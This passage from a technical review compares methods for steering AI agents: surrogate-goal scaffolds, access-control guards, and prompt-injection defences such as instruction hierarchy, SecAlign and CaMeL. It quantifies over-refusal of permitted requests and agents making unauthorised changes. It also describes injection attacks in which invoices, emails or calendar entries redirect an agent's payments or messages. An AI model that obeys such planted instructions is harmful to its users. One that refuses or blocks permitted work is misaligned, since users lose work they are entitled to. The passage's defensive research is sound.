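GPT-4 wrote 5,120 candidate non-threat scenarios, half with an accidental fire and half with a deliberate one. The researchers then used GPT-4 to discard those that broke the instructions or contained a threat, which left 1,216. Of the 266 deliberate cases among these, GPT-4 classified 72% as involving performance art and 55% as involving eccentric rich people. An artist who announces he will burn his own banknotes on stage differs from a surrogate threat only in that he demands nothing, so these cases are close to the intended boundary of the surrogate goal.

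In some scenarios stopping the fire is sensible and in others it is a waste of effort. The researchers therefore did not mark the answers right or wrong. They measured how far each method moved the probability of stepping in, and converted the scores to percentages by taking square roots:

| Method | Approximate shift in the probability of preventing the burning |
|---|---|
| Three steps in separate contexts | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
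| Explanatory prompt, with chain of thought | a bit over 5% |
| Fine-tuned models given the explanatory prompt | about 9% |
| Explanatory prompt, without chain of thought | over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues think a shift above 10% would be unacceptable in most circumstances. For the three-step method, the standard deviation was about as large as the shift, so some of the 1–5% may be noise.

These figures are root mean squares, so very different patterns of change can produce the same figure. A shift of 5% could mean that the agent moved by 5 percentage points in every scenario, or that it completely reversed its decision in about three of the 1,216 scenarios and changed nothing elsewhere, since $0.05^2 \times 1216 \approx 3$. The concentrated pattern is more likely for a scaffold, because an input either triggers the detection step or doesn't. A developer could then find the few affected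 scenarios and correct the detection prompt. A small shift in every scenario is more plausible for a prompt or a change in the weights, and it gives the developer no specific error to fix.

The 9% for fine-tuning applies to fine-tuned models that also had the explanatory prompt in their input, as variant C does, so the prompt may account for some of it. It is still the clearest sign in the experiment that fine-tuning had side effects. Every training example contained a threat of some kind, so adding ordinary fires to the training set might reduce the shift, though the researchers did not try this.

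### Knowledge, mathematics, code and opinions

To save money, the researchers asked only ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects (570 in total) and ten from each of MATH's 35 combinations of subject and difficulty (350 in total). They used all of HumanEval. Each model answered each question once, and an answer in the wrong format counted as a mistake.

The explanatory prompt was the most likely to cause a large loss of capability, but the loss varied by model and benchmark. Claude 3 Opus got much worse, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did not get worse at all. Oesterheld and colleagues attribute most of Claude's drop to more frequent refusals, based on a brief look at the answers.

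The prompt included labelled examples meant to prevent this. A request to answer a multiple-choice question correctly and a request to find a bug in some code were both marked as cases where the extra instructions do not apply. A long passage about extortion may make a cautious model suspicious of whatever follows it, but nobody tested that explanation. If refusals are the whole cause, Claude could still do the mathematics, and a retry might recover some of the answers. Even so, when an agent declines a harmless task, the user doesn't get the work they asked for. Developers also can't assume that one strong model will tolerate such a prompt just because another did, so they have to repeat the check whenever they change the model.

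Fine-tuning and the three-step method had either no effect on these benchmarks or one near the smallest the samples could detect. If a model gets 80% of the 570 MMLU questions right and the two runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 percentage points. For a model that gets half of the 350 MATH questions right, it is about 7.4 points. Using the same questions before and after probably narrows both margins, but a loss of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

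Results on 654 questions from TruthfulQA were similar. Scores fell only under the explanatory prompt, and only for a few models.

The researchers also looked for changes in the opinions the models express. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published sets of statements that a person with a given trait, such as narcissism or a desire for powerful positions, would accept or reject. The researchers picked 22 traits and 100 statements for each, then asked every model whether it agreed. The three-step method reliably left agreement unchanged, while the explanatory prompt caused small changes. Under that prompt GPT-4 also refused to answer far more often, although it had lost nothing on the capability benchmarks.

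The finding on agreement rests on little data. Models often refused to give an opinion, and the researchers kept a statement only if every combination of model and method had answered it. That left 197 of the 2,200 statements. Of these, 45 concern willingness to defer to experts, two concern narcissism, and none concern the desire to acquire wealth, the trait that a new aversion to burning money seems most likely to affect. This filter also removes the cases where a method made a model more likely to refuse, so the change in refusals is the more informative result.

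### Why an unflagged input loses nothing

On unrelated tasks, if the three-step method's detection call flags nothing, the response call receives the same input as the unmodified model. Any loss in performance on these tasks must therefore come from questions that the detection call flags by mistake.

Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of ordinary inputs that the wrapper misroutes. Let $a_0$ be the unmodified model's accuracy on those inputs and $a_1$ its accuracy after misrouting. Then

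$$\text{expected loss} = f\,(a_0 - a_1).$$

If the wrapper misroutes 1% of inputs and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by $0.01 \times 40 = 0.4$ percentage points, from 80% to 79.6%. This assumes that the unmodified model also gets 80% on the other inputs. The wrapper would have to misroute 5% of inputs to reduce overall accuracy as much as a prompt that lowers accuracy by only 2 points on every input.

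The benchmarks are too coarse to test this account closely. A loss of 0.4 points is less than a tenth of the margin of error on MMLU, and even a wrapper that misrouted 10% of questions and lost 4 points might have looked harmless. The case for the wrapper therefore rests more on the argument about identical inputs than on the measured scores. Counting false positives directly would be a much more sensitive test. If the detection call flagged none of the 570 MMLU questions, a developer could be 95% confident that the false-positive rate on such questions was below about 0.5%.

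That rate would hold only for questions like MMLU's. An agent that reads final payment demands and negotiates with aggressive suppliers for a firm will see many more messages that resemble threats, and there $f$ could be higher and each error could do more harm. The 266 scenarios of deliberate burning resemble these conditions more than the quiz questions do, but they make up only 22% of the non-threat set, so the average mostly reflects the 950 accidental fires.

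The argument also assumes that each input stands alone, as in the experiment, where the agent reads one scenario and makes one decision. In a long negotiation, the harness would have to choose which version of a translated threat to keep in the agent's history. If it kept the translation, the agent might later write to ScamCo about rumours that ScamCo never mentioned. If it kept the original, the agent would see in a later call that only banknotes were at stake and might reverse its earlier decision. Once the wrapper has rewritten one message, the guarantee of identical inputs no longer covers the rest of the conversation, so even a correct detection can have side effects that the formula above leaves out.

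### Weaknesses in the comparison

Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their results favour the three-step scaffold, because it nearly matched fine-tuning on surrogate threats and had smaller side effects. The evidence that it beats the explanatory prompt is good, because both methods ran on the same models and scenarios, and the scaffold did better on fidelity and nearly every side effect.

The comparison with fine-tuning is much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, where the three-step method often broke down because the model refused to do the translation. They obtained valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios and greyed out those results in their figures. No model therefore has a full set of results for both methods. The three-step method's close second place comes from other models, each measured against its own baseline, and some baselines are easier to match.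 For instance, a model that ignores nearly all default threats needs hardly any steering. The fine-tuned models also faced only 32 test scenarios, which widens the worst-case margin on their scores from 0.007 to about 0.012.

The refusals are a finding about wrappers in their own right. The translation call asks a model to turn a harmless threat into a harmful one, which is the kind of request that safety training teaches models to decline. Leaving out the failed scenarios hides what this would cost in use. Suppose the harness falls back on the original text whenever the translator refuses, and the model would give in to default threats 60% of the time but to surrogate threats only 10% of the time. Even if the other 55 scenarios were perfect, the score would be

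$$\frac{46}{101} \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.114,$$

which corresponds to a typical gap of about 34 percentage points. The scenarios that survived may also have been the milder ones, which would flatter the score further.

The prompted methods may also have had an advantage because of how the researchers wrote the prompts. Over a few rounds, they read the models' reasoning, found common errors and reworded the instructions. If they did this with the same 101 scenarios they used for scoring, the explanatory prompt and the scaffold were refined on the scenarios used to score them, while the fine-tuned models were tested on scenarios kept out of training.

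The models' age also limits how far the results apply. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, although the paper appeared in April 2026. Newer models may follow the explanatory prompt more faithfully or refuse fewer translations. The argument about identical inputs doesn't depend on which models were tested, but the size of the prompt's disadvantage probably does.

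The threateners also didn't try very hard. The experimental setup included options to vary the sums of money, to make the threat aggressive, calm, subtle or obvious, and to have the threatener argue that the target should care about the burned money. The published results use none of these options. The last would be especially informative, because a threatener who knows about the surrogate goal has a reason to make the agent respond to that goal more strongly than it should.

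Oesterheld and colleagues regard longer interactions and additional players as mostly technical problems that call for more training data. They see a deeper difficulty when the default threat has no clear counterpart. If Alice's attack on Bob would also draw in a third party, but burning her money would not affect that party, the two threats differ even at an equal price. Giving in to both at the same rate would then be the wrong target. They suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the steered agent with each kind of threat, which would test whether the surrogate goal serves its purpose without requiring the responses to match one to one.

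Nobody appears to have published a replication so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) paid for part of the experiment, but its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists no repeat or extension among its work in the first half of the year. CLR has moved on to a related question, whether models willingly make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for testing this. The tests are designed to find clear mistakes by existing models and do not compare ways of giving a model a surrogate goal. CLR also says that very limited staff capacity has held back its progress on safe Pareto improvements.

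## Access rules in the agent's prompt or in a second agent

Access rules are an easier target than surrogate goals because each request has one right decision, permit or deny, which the developer can specify in advance. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of two ways to enforce such rules. One puts them in the agent's own system prompt, and the other puts them in a guard, a wrapper that permits or denies what the agent proposes. The paper reports that a GPT-4 agent with the rules in its prompt answered only 3.2% of permitted hospital requests correctly, compared with 100% for the guard, though both figures can be misleading.

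### Two agents and three places for the rules

The hospital agent, EHRAgent, answers questions about intensive-care patients by writing code that queries ten databases. Xiang and colleagues gave its users three roles (physician, nurse and general administrator), each with access to only some of the data. An administrator may look up costs, for instance, but not diagnoses. Of the 316 test requests, 154 need only data that the user may see, and the agent should deny the other 162.

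The web agent, SeeAct, carries out tasks on websites by choosing the next click or text entry. Six rules limit what it may do based on the user's profile. Users must have a membership to shop, a vaccination to book a flight and a driving licence to rent or buy a car. They must be at least 18 to book a hotel and at least 15 to apply for a job, and only users in certain countries may search for films or music. The test set has 100 permitted and 100 forbidden tasks.

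In the first arrangement, the agent's system prompt contains the rules and an instruction to print a denial message when a request breaks one. In the second, a separate model receives the rules, the request and the agent's output, and gives a written judgment on whether to let the output through. The agent itself does not receive the rules.

The third arrangement, GuardAgent, gives the same material to a second agent that turns it into a program. The second agent first writes a plan that identifies the user's role, what that role may access and what the hospital agent's code tried to access. It then writes Python to compare the permitted access with the attempted access, using ready-made checking functions and worked examples, and an ordinary interpreter runs the code. If the code crashes, the model can try up to three times to repair it.

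Running code helps with exact matching. Several hospital databases have a column called "patientunitstayid", which administrators may see in the patient database but not in the one for vital signs. The model that judged requests in words confused the two, while the code kept a separate list of columns for each database. In another case, a nurse's request needed the diagnosis database, and the same model added that database to the nurse's permissions. But code follows a mistaken rule exactly. The rules printed in the paper require people booking flights to be unvaccinated, which must be a mistake, although it did no obvious damage to the results for that rule.

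With GPT-4 in every role, the results were:

| Arrangement | Hospital: right decisions | Hospital: permitted requests answered correctly | Web: right decisions | Web: permitted tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 81.0% | 3.2% | 77.5% | 71.0% |
| Second model judging in words | 97.5% | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Second agent running code | 98.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |

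The code-writing guard therefore had the highest fidelity, though it still let through 20 of the 100 forbidden web tasks. It had the most trouble with the rule on films and music, which covers many kinds of request.

### Why the prompted agent did so badly

An agent can fail a permitted request by denying it or by getting it wrong, and the published figures are enough to separate the two. The prompted hospital agent denied 147 of the 162 forbidden requests, a recall of 90.7%. Its precision was 76.6%, the share of its denials that were correct. It therefore made about $147/0.766 \approx 192$ denials, of which about 45 were of permitted requests.

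The 45 wrongful denials are 29% of the 154 permitted requests. The agent answered five correctly, which leaves 104 that it neither denied nor answered correctly. Wrongful denials therefore explain at most 29 of the 97 percentage points lost, since the agent might have got some of the 45 wrong anyway. Most of the 104 must be wrong answers, though a few may be refusals worded differently, because only the exact denial message counted as a denial. In the web results, too, the prompted agent denied only about three of the 29 permitted tasks that it lost.

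Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra burden that the rules place on the agent. That is plausible, but the size of the loss depends partly on how they chose the questions. From the 580 questions in the original hospital test, they kept the 183 that EHRAgent had answered correctly with GPT-4, then added others that it could also answer. The agent therefore started at 100%, and changing the prompt could only lower its score. If a new prompt randomly changed which questions the agent could answer, but not how many, its score on the selected questions would still fall to around a third.

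A score of 3.2% is far below a third, so selection can't fully explain it. All three Llama models did better with the same rules in the prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 59.7% of the permitted requests correctly, on questions chosen because GPT-4 could answer them. This looks more like a problem GPT-4 had with one particular prompt, perhaps with the output format, than a general loss of accuracy from stating rules. The Llama scores don't prove this, because changing the agent's model changes its ability as well as its response to the rules.

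Some later work separates the guard's errors from the model's. *AgentGuardian* (2026), which tests learned access policies, counts legitimate requests that the guard rejects separately from those that fail because the model reasons badly.

### What the guard's 100% means

The researchers selected tasks that the unmodified agents had already solved, so those agents would score 100% on the permitted ones. A guard that acts only on finished output cannot improve or damage an answer it lets through, just as the three-step method for surrogate goals leaves an unflagged question unchanged. The score of 100% therefore means only that the guard denied nothing it should have permitted.

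The code-writing guard with GPT-4 made no wrongful denials in 154 hospital requests and 100 web tasks. A developer could therefore be 95% confident that its true rates of wrongful denial on similar inputs were below about 2% and 3%, respectively.

Other rows of the results are also inconsistent. With Llama 3.1 70B, the same guard caught 83 of the 100 forbidden web tasks, and 85.6% of its denials were correct. It must have made about $83/0.856 \approx 97$ denials, including 14 of permitted tasks. The paper counts a permitted task as a success only if the guard permits it *and* the agent acts correctly, so the score on these tasks cannot exceed 86%, but the paper reports 100%. By the same calculation, the highest possible score with Llama 3.3 on the web tasks is about 92%. When GPT-4 judged hospital requests in words, it wrongly denied about eight, so its highest possible score is about 95%.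 Perhaps the researchers scored the agents' answers without applying the guard's denials.

Testing on solved tasks also overstates the effect of wrongful denials, because in ordinary use some of the denied tasks would have failed anyway. SeeAct with GPT-4 completes 40.8% of tasks in its original benchmark. At that rate, wrongly denying 14% of permitted tasks would lower the completion rate by about 5.7 percentage points, assuming the guard's mistakes are unrelated to task difficulty. For a stronger agent, the loss would be closer to 14 points.

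### Newer models with rules in their prompts

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) compared prompting, a two-step wrapper and fine-tuning on a task where a model had to translate questions into database queries, but only if the user's role allowed access to the data. With prompting, one model decided whether access was allowed and wrote the query in a single step. With the wrapper, one model wrote the query without seeing the access policy, and a second call checked the query against it.

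The two-step version, in which a second call checks access, did better. On BIRD, a set of large business-style databases, 35% of GPT-4o-mini's refusals were wrongful with a single call, compared with about 23% with two. The two-step version also caught 95% of the forbidden requests, up from 76%. Small models fine-tuned with LoRA were even better at balancing refusals with producing queries that worked. Longer and more complex policies made every method less reliable. All the models tested were small or older.

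*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks with tools under rules such as a $500 limit on transfers. Without the rules, the model rejected none of the permitted requests. With the rules in its prompt, it rejected 8.8% of them in the main test and 9.2% in a set of less familiar scenarios. The rules also reduced violations from over 98% of the episodes that invited one to between 13 and 15%. The zero is again partly due to selection, since the researchers built the tests from calls that an agent without the rules had already made successfully. Still, rejecting about 9% of permitted requests is a real loss, though a far smaller one than the hospital agent's.

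An instruction to be careful can cause a larger drop in task success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks and checks whether the user authorised every change they make. The standard prompt already told the agents to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet across 11 models they changed something without asking in 38.8% of ambiguous tasks. A stricter rule to confirm first cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71%. It also lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points for GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, because a run ends with the agent's final response, so an agent that stops to ask may never get an answer.

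Newer models still perform worse when the rules are in their prompts, but the losses measured so far come mostly from unnecessary refusals and questions. In *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026), an agent that retrieves data under usage policies succeeded in 88.7% of 600 runs, and nearly all its errors were refusals of legitimate requests.

It is less clear whether rules also make current agents worse at the permitted work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports 2,640 trials of business tasks that included a prohibition. The agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of trials, and most failures were in the work they were supposed to do. Nobody ran the same tasks without the prohibitions, so it is unknown whether the rules contributed to those failures. None of these studies repeats the hospital comparison with a current model by counting correct answers with and without the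 rules.

### False denials by later guards

Moving the rules into a separate guard does not always reduce unnecessary refusals. Shang and colleagues also had several guards judge a fixed set of tool calls. GPT-6-luna blocked 15.1% of permitted episodes in the main test, compared with 8.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 with the rules in its own prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked only 5.2%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned as a guard let violations through in 8.2% of the episodes that invited them, the lowest rate of any system tested. Fine-tuning made it miss far fewer violations but raised the share of permitted episodes it blocked from 3.6% to 7.5%.

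False positives also accumulate over long tasks. On VIOLA, a separate benchmark of recorded multi-agent work, the fine-tuned guard blocked at least one call in two-thirds of the runs that broke no rule. There were only 18 such runs, so the figure is rough. The recordings averaged about 15 calls each, so if the guard wrongly blocked 7% of calls, independently of one another, that would produce the same figure.

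The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the block. The hospital guard's denial ended the task, whereas *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) let the agent try again. The paper tested customer-service agents on 50 airline tasks, 24 of which called for a refusal and 26 for a change such as a new booking. Every agent had the airline's policy in its prompt. Some also had code guards generated automatically by an earlier system, ToolGuard. Others had a second model that read the whole conversation before each change and checked it against the policy and a checklist. If this model blocked the call, it gave the agent feedback on what was missing. The scores give the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

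| Agent | Policy in prompt only | With code guards | With model verifier | Mean delay added by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 13 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 19 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 45 s |

The code guards hurt the strongest agent, Sonnet 4.6, the most. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, it succeeded consistently on 13 without the guards and on five with them. The guards blocked 203 of the 258 changes it attempted on those tasks, while the model verifier blocked 93 of 255. Some blocks were correct, because an agent may try to book before the customer has confirmed. After the verifier blocked a change, the agent could usually supply the missing step and continue. The code guards returned a fixed error message, and the agent often retried blindly.

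This reverses the hospital result, where code did better than judgement in words, because the rules are different. Code can look up in a table whether a nurse may read a database. But 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results, such as whether the customer has agreed to the price, and code that receives only the proposed call cannot check them.

Kang and colleagues state this limit exactly. Let $A$ be the proposed call, $H$ everything that came before it, and $p(H,A)$ the probability that the call complies with the policy. Suppose a guard estimates this probability and pays the squared error. The best guard that sees only $A$ then does worse than the best guard that sees both by

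$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big].$$

Suppose identical booking calls follow a customer's confirmation half the time. Then $p$ is 1 for the calls that follow a confirmation and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.25, and a guard that cannot tell them apart can do no better than chance when it permits or blocks a call. The experimental results are consistent with this. When the verifier had only the written policy and the conversation, GPT-5.4 completed 26% of its attempts at tasks that required a change. When the conversation was hidden from the verifier, GPT-5.4 completed none of 104 attempts.

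The checking call should therefore be separate but still have full information. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls against the same policy and checklist, its score rose by 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the separate verifier. Even a verifier with full information can apply the rules too literally. In one Gemini task, it blocked a change because the customer had confirmed in a full sentence rather than with the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four attempts without the verifier, but only once with it.

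Across all three agents, the verifier's gains came mainly from tasks that called for refusal. On tasks that required a change, seven results improved and five got worse, which is no evidence of benefit or harm. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out a weakness in checking only the calls that change something. If the agent skips an early step in the procedure, such a check detects the omission only at the end.

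### Delay, and guards with nothing to catch

The verifier's delays are large relative to the tasks, which took 32 to 68 seconds on average without it. Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to check GPT-5.4's calls removed nearly all of the delay but cut the gain from 12 percentage points to 6. GuardAgent was even slower in relative terms, taking about as long as the agent it guarded.

Small guards trained for the job are much faster. One in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) takes about 27 milliseconds per check, while the web agent it monitors takes 2.86 seconds per action. With the guard, the agent completed 16.3% of tasks without breaking a policy, up from 10.2% but still low. The guard did poorly on the unfamiliar rules of Shang and colleagues. It let violations through in about a third of the episodes it should have blocked, though it wrongly blocked only 2.8% of permitted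 episodes.

A faster guard can also be stricter. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a fast permission check took 1.33 seconds per normal task, compared with 4.80 for a language model acting as judge. Agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the fast check and 57 with the judge, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Neither guard let a violation through, but the agent committed none without a guard either, so in that test the guards could only add delay and wrongful denials. A developer therefore needs to test the agent without a guard before concluding that the guard prevented violations.

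## Teaching agents to ignore instructions hidden in data

An access rule limits what an agent's own user may ask for, but agents also read text that their users did not write, and some of it contains instructions. A supplier's invoice might include an instruction for the purchasing agent to pay a different account. Security researchers call such planted text a prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the user's request and the invoice as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which part has authority. The goal is for the agent to obey the user and treat emails, web pages and tool results as information.

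Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that most instructions in third-party text are harmless and that agents need to follow many of them, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. An agent that ignored them all would resist every attack hidden in the text but could not complete the purchase.

### How AgentDojo measures utility and attack success

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that much of the later work uses. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the final state of the inbox or bank account, because an injection that fools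 the agent could also fool a language model acting as judge.

The benchmark has three measures. Utility without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it still completes the user's task. Attack success is the share of those cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

The last two can add up to more than 100%, because an agent can do both. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a later defence, breaks the results down by setting. In the Slack cases, undefended GPT-4o completed the user's task 64% of the time and the attacker's 92% of the time, so it must have done both in at least 56% of cases. High utility under attack therefore doesn't show that an agent resisted the attack.

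The same results can also produce different headline figures, depending on how they are averaged. Debenedetti and colleagues report 47.7% attack success for undefended GPT-4o, while DRIFT and *AgentSys* (2026), another later defence, report 51.7%. The breakdown in AgentSys shows 300 successes in 629 cases, which is 47.7%, but averaging the four settings' rates equally gives 51.7%. The benchmark itself has also changed. *SecOPD* (2026) used a later version with 949 cases, because the office setting had grown from 240 cases to 560. Figures from separate papers can therefore differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the defences.

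Utility without attack is measured on only 97 tasks. The paper reports GPT-4o's score as 69.0%, plus or minus 3.6 points, but that is the margin for 629 independent tasks. The margin for 97 tasks is about 9 points.

### Delimiters and repeated requests

In one prompt defence, the harness puts special symbols before and after each tool result, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between them. Another defence repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the most recent instruction in the input is always the user's.

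Debenedetti and colleagues tested repetition on GPT-4o in 2024. Utility rose from 69.0% to 85.5% without attack and from 50.1% to 67.3% under attack. Attack success fell to 27.8%. The paper gives the undefended model's rate as 48% in one table and 58% in another.

Chance alone would not easily produce a gain of 16 points, even with only 97 tasks. The researchers suggest that the defences helped by putting more emphasis on the original instructions. If so, repetition mainly corrected GPT-4o's tendency to lose track of its task in long tool results, and a model without that weakness would gain less. The side effect was welcome here, but fidelity was still poor, with more than a quarter of the attacks succeeding.

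### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares an ordinary language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes ranking the sources of text and training the model to favour the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The original ranking put the system message first, the user second and tool results last.

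Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, apply the idea to GPT-5-Mini, with the application developer ranked between the system message and the user. They define the rule formally. $\mathcal{B}_0$ contains every response the model could give. Counting down from the highest-ranked source, $\mathcal{C}_i$ contains the responses that obey source $i$. The responses still allowed after source $i$ are then

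$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system message requires valid JSON and the user asks for a sonnet with no brackets, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request.

The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but many injections don't conflict with any other instruction. Suppose the user wants a summary of the inbox, and one of the emails asks for a copy to go to a stranger. The agent can do both, so an agent that follows the rule literally would obey the email. To prevent this, a higher-ranked source has to state that tool results carry no authority, or the model has to learn it separately.

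Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning. Another model wrote lower-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranked instruction, and a short program checked each response. The researchers kept the tasks easy so that failures would come from not following the ranking, rather than from the difficulty of the task. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message had declared public, and counted a refusal as a failure. To protect general capability, they mixed in some ordinary tasks, including tool use and writing.

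Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, stayed at 83%, and scores on the AIME mathematics competition went from 93% to 94%. Conversational quality, which those two tests don't measure, declined slightly. The model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on typical ChatGPT questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

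### How SecAlign disabled an agent without lowering its MMLU score

*SecAlign* (2024) uses DPO, the preference training described earlier, to teach a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data. The harness places untrusted text in its own section of the input, and each training example has an instruction inserted there. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, which contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer gives the recipe, and the rejected answer discusses yoga.

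The original paper reported almost no loss of utility. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, tested it on agent tasks, and developed an improved version, also called Meta-SecAlign.

| Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo | MMLU | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.3% | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
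| SecAlign | 85.8% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 85.9% | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

SecAlign lowered the model's MMLU score by only half a point but removed nearly all of its ability to act as an agent. The model completed six of the 97 tasks, so its perfect security score is weak evidence that it resists injected instructions.

This happened because SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model could succeed in training by ignoring whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message, so the trained model ignored the request. For example, when a user asked it to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

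Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the stray instructions at the start of the data. It also trains on the unmodified model's own answers, whereas SecAlign used answers from an old dataset written by text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. Either change alone gave 15.5% utility, and the two together gave 84.5%. Answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave only 57.7% and let more attacks through. Training a model on its own answers should change its style less, which fits the better results that Oesterheld and colleagues got from GPT-3.5's own answers.

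The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to Llama 3.3. The unmodified model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop, and the training happened to fix both faults, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not establish. Other models did slightly worse after training. Qwen3.6-27B, from 2026, went from 89.7% to 87.6% without attack, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. Llama 4 Scout completed two fewer of the 97 tasks, and a small Qwen3 model completed one fewer. Any of these small losses could be chance, but Qwen3.6-27B also scored lower on all six of its other utility tests, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. Seven drops out of seven would be unlikely if the training had no effect, so it probably does reduce utility slightly.

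Training a model to ignore commands in data can make it better at handling text that contains them. Chen and colleagues asked models to paraphrase imperative sentences. Meta-SecAlign, which was trained this way, paraphrased 78.9% of them correctly, compared with 19.8% for the unmodified model, which often carried out the command instead.

SecOPD, which trains reasoning models to resist injections, examined 46 mathematics problems that the model had solved before training but missed afterwards. Only four of the misses were reasoning errors. In 20 cases the final answer switched to an unrelated problem, in ten the model never finished its answer, and in 12 the answer was correct but the marking program did not recognise it. The training seems to have disturbed how the model finishes its answers more than its mathematics, although an answer to a different problem is still useless to the user.

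Commercial models are now trained to resist injections, but how reliably they do so varies with the situation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro completed 92.8% of AgentDojo tasks without attack and 90.6% under attack, and 2.3% of attacks succeeded. On SEP, a benchmark of simpler text tasks with an extra instruction in the data, it followed that instruction in 74.6% of cases. GPT-5's attack success rate was 0.2% on AgentDojo and 52.6% on SEP. Both are complete products with undisclosed defences, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

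### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which restricts what untrusted text can affect, so its protection doesn't depend on the model resisting injections. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains this approach with the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe.

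A planning model receives the request before the agent has read anything else. It writes a short program, roughly as follows:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
text = quarantined_model("format this", schedule)
email.send(text, "john.doe@company.com")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. The first line fetches the calendar and stores the result as a variable. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags such variables with information for later checks, including where the data came from. The planning model never receives the contents.

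On the second line, the interpreter passes the calendar text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to send the schedule elsewhere, the instruction may well distort the text this model returns, but the model cannot send anything. On the third line, the interpreter checks the email against a policy, a small function that looks at the tags, and then sends it. The address came from the user, and the program contains no second email, so the schedule goes only to John Doe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the injection could still change what the email says.

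If the user had asked to send the schedule to "whoever I'm meeting at three", the address would have to come from the calendar, and anyone able to edit the entry could choose it. The fixed program does not prevent this, but the tags let the interpreter tell that the address came from the calendar, so a policy can block the email. The same policy would wrongly block the email when the entry is genuine. According to CaMeLoT, policies also cannot express requirements about the order of events over time.

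The guarantee can be stated compactly. Let $u$ be the user's request and $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ the tool results. An ordinary agent chooses its next action as

$$a_t = g(u, d_1, \ldots, d_{t-1}),$$

so every tool result can influence every later action. CaMeL first fixes a program $\pi = f(u)$. The data can then set the values of variables and decide which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a call that $\pi$ does not contain.

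The argument that the three-step scaffold for surrogate goals preserves general capability relied on identical inputs. It doesn't apply to CaMeL, because CaMeL's planning model works without tool results on every task, including harmless ones.

### Why a fixed program loses tasks

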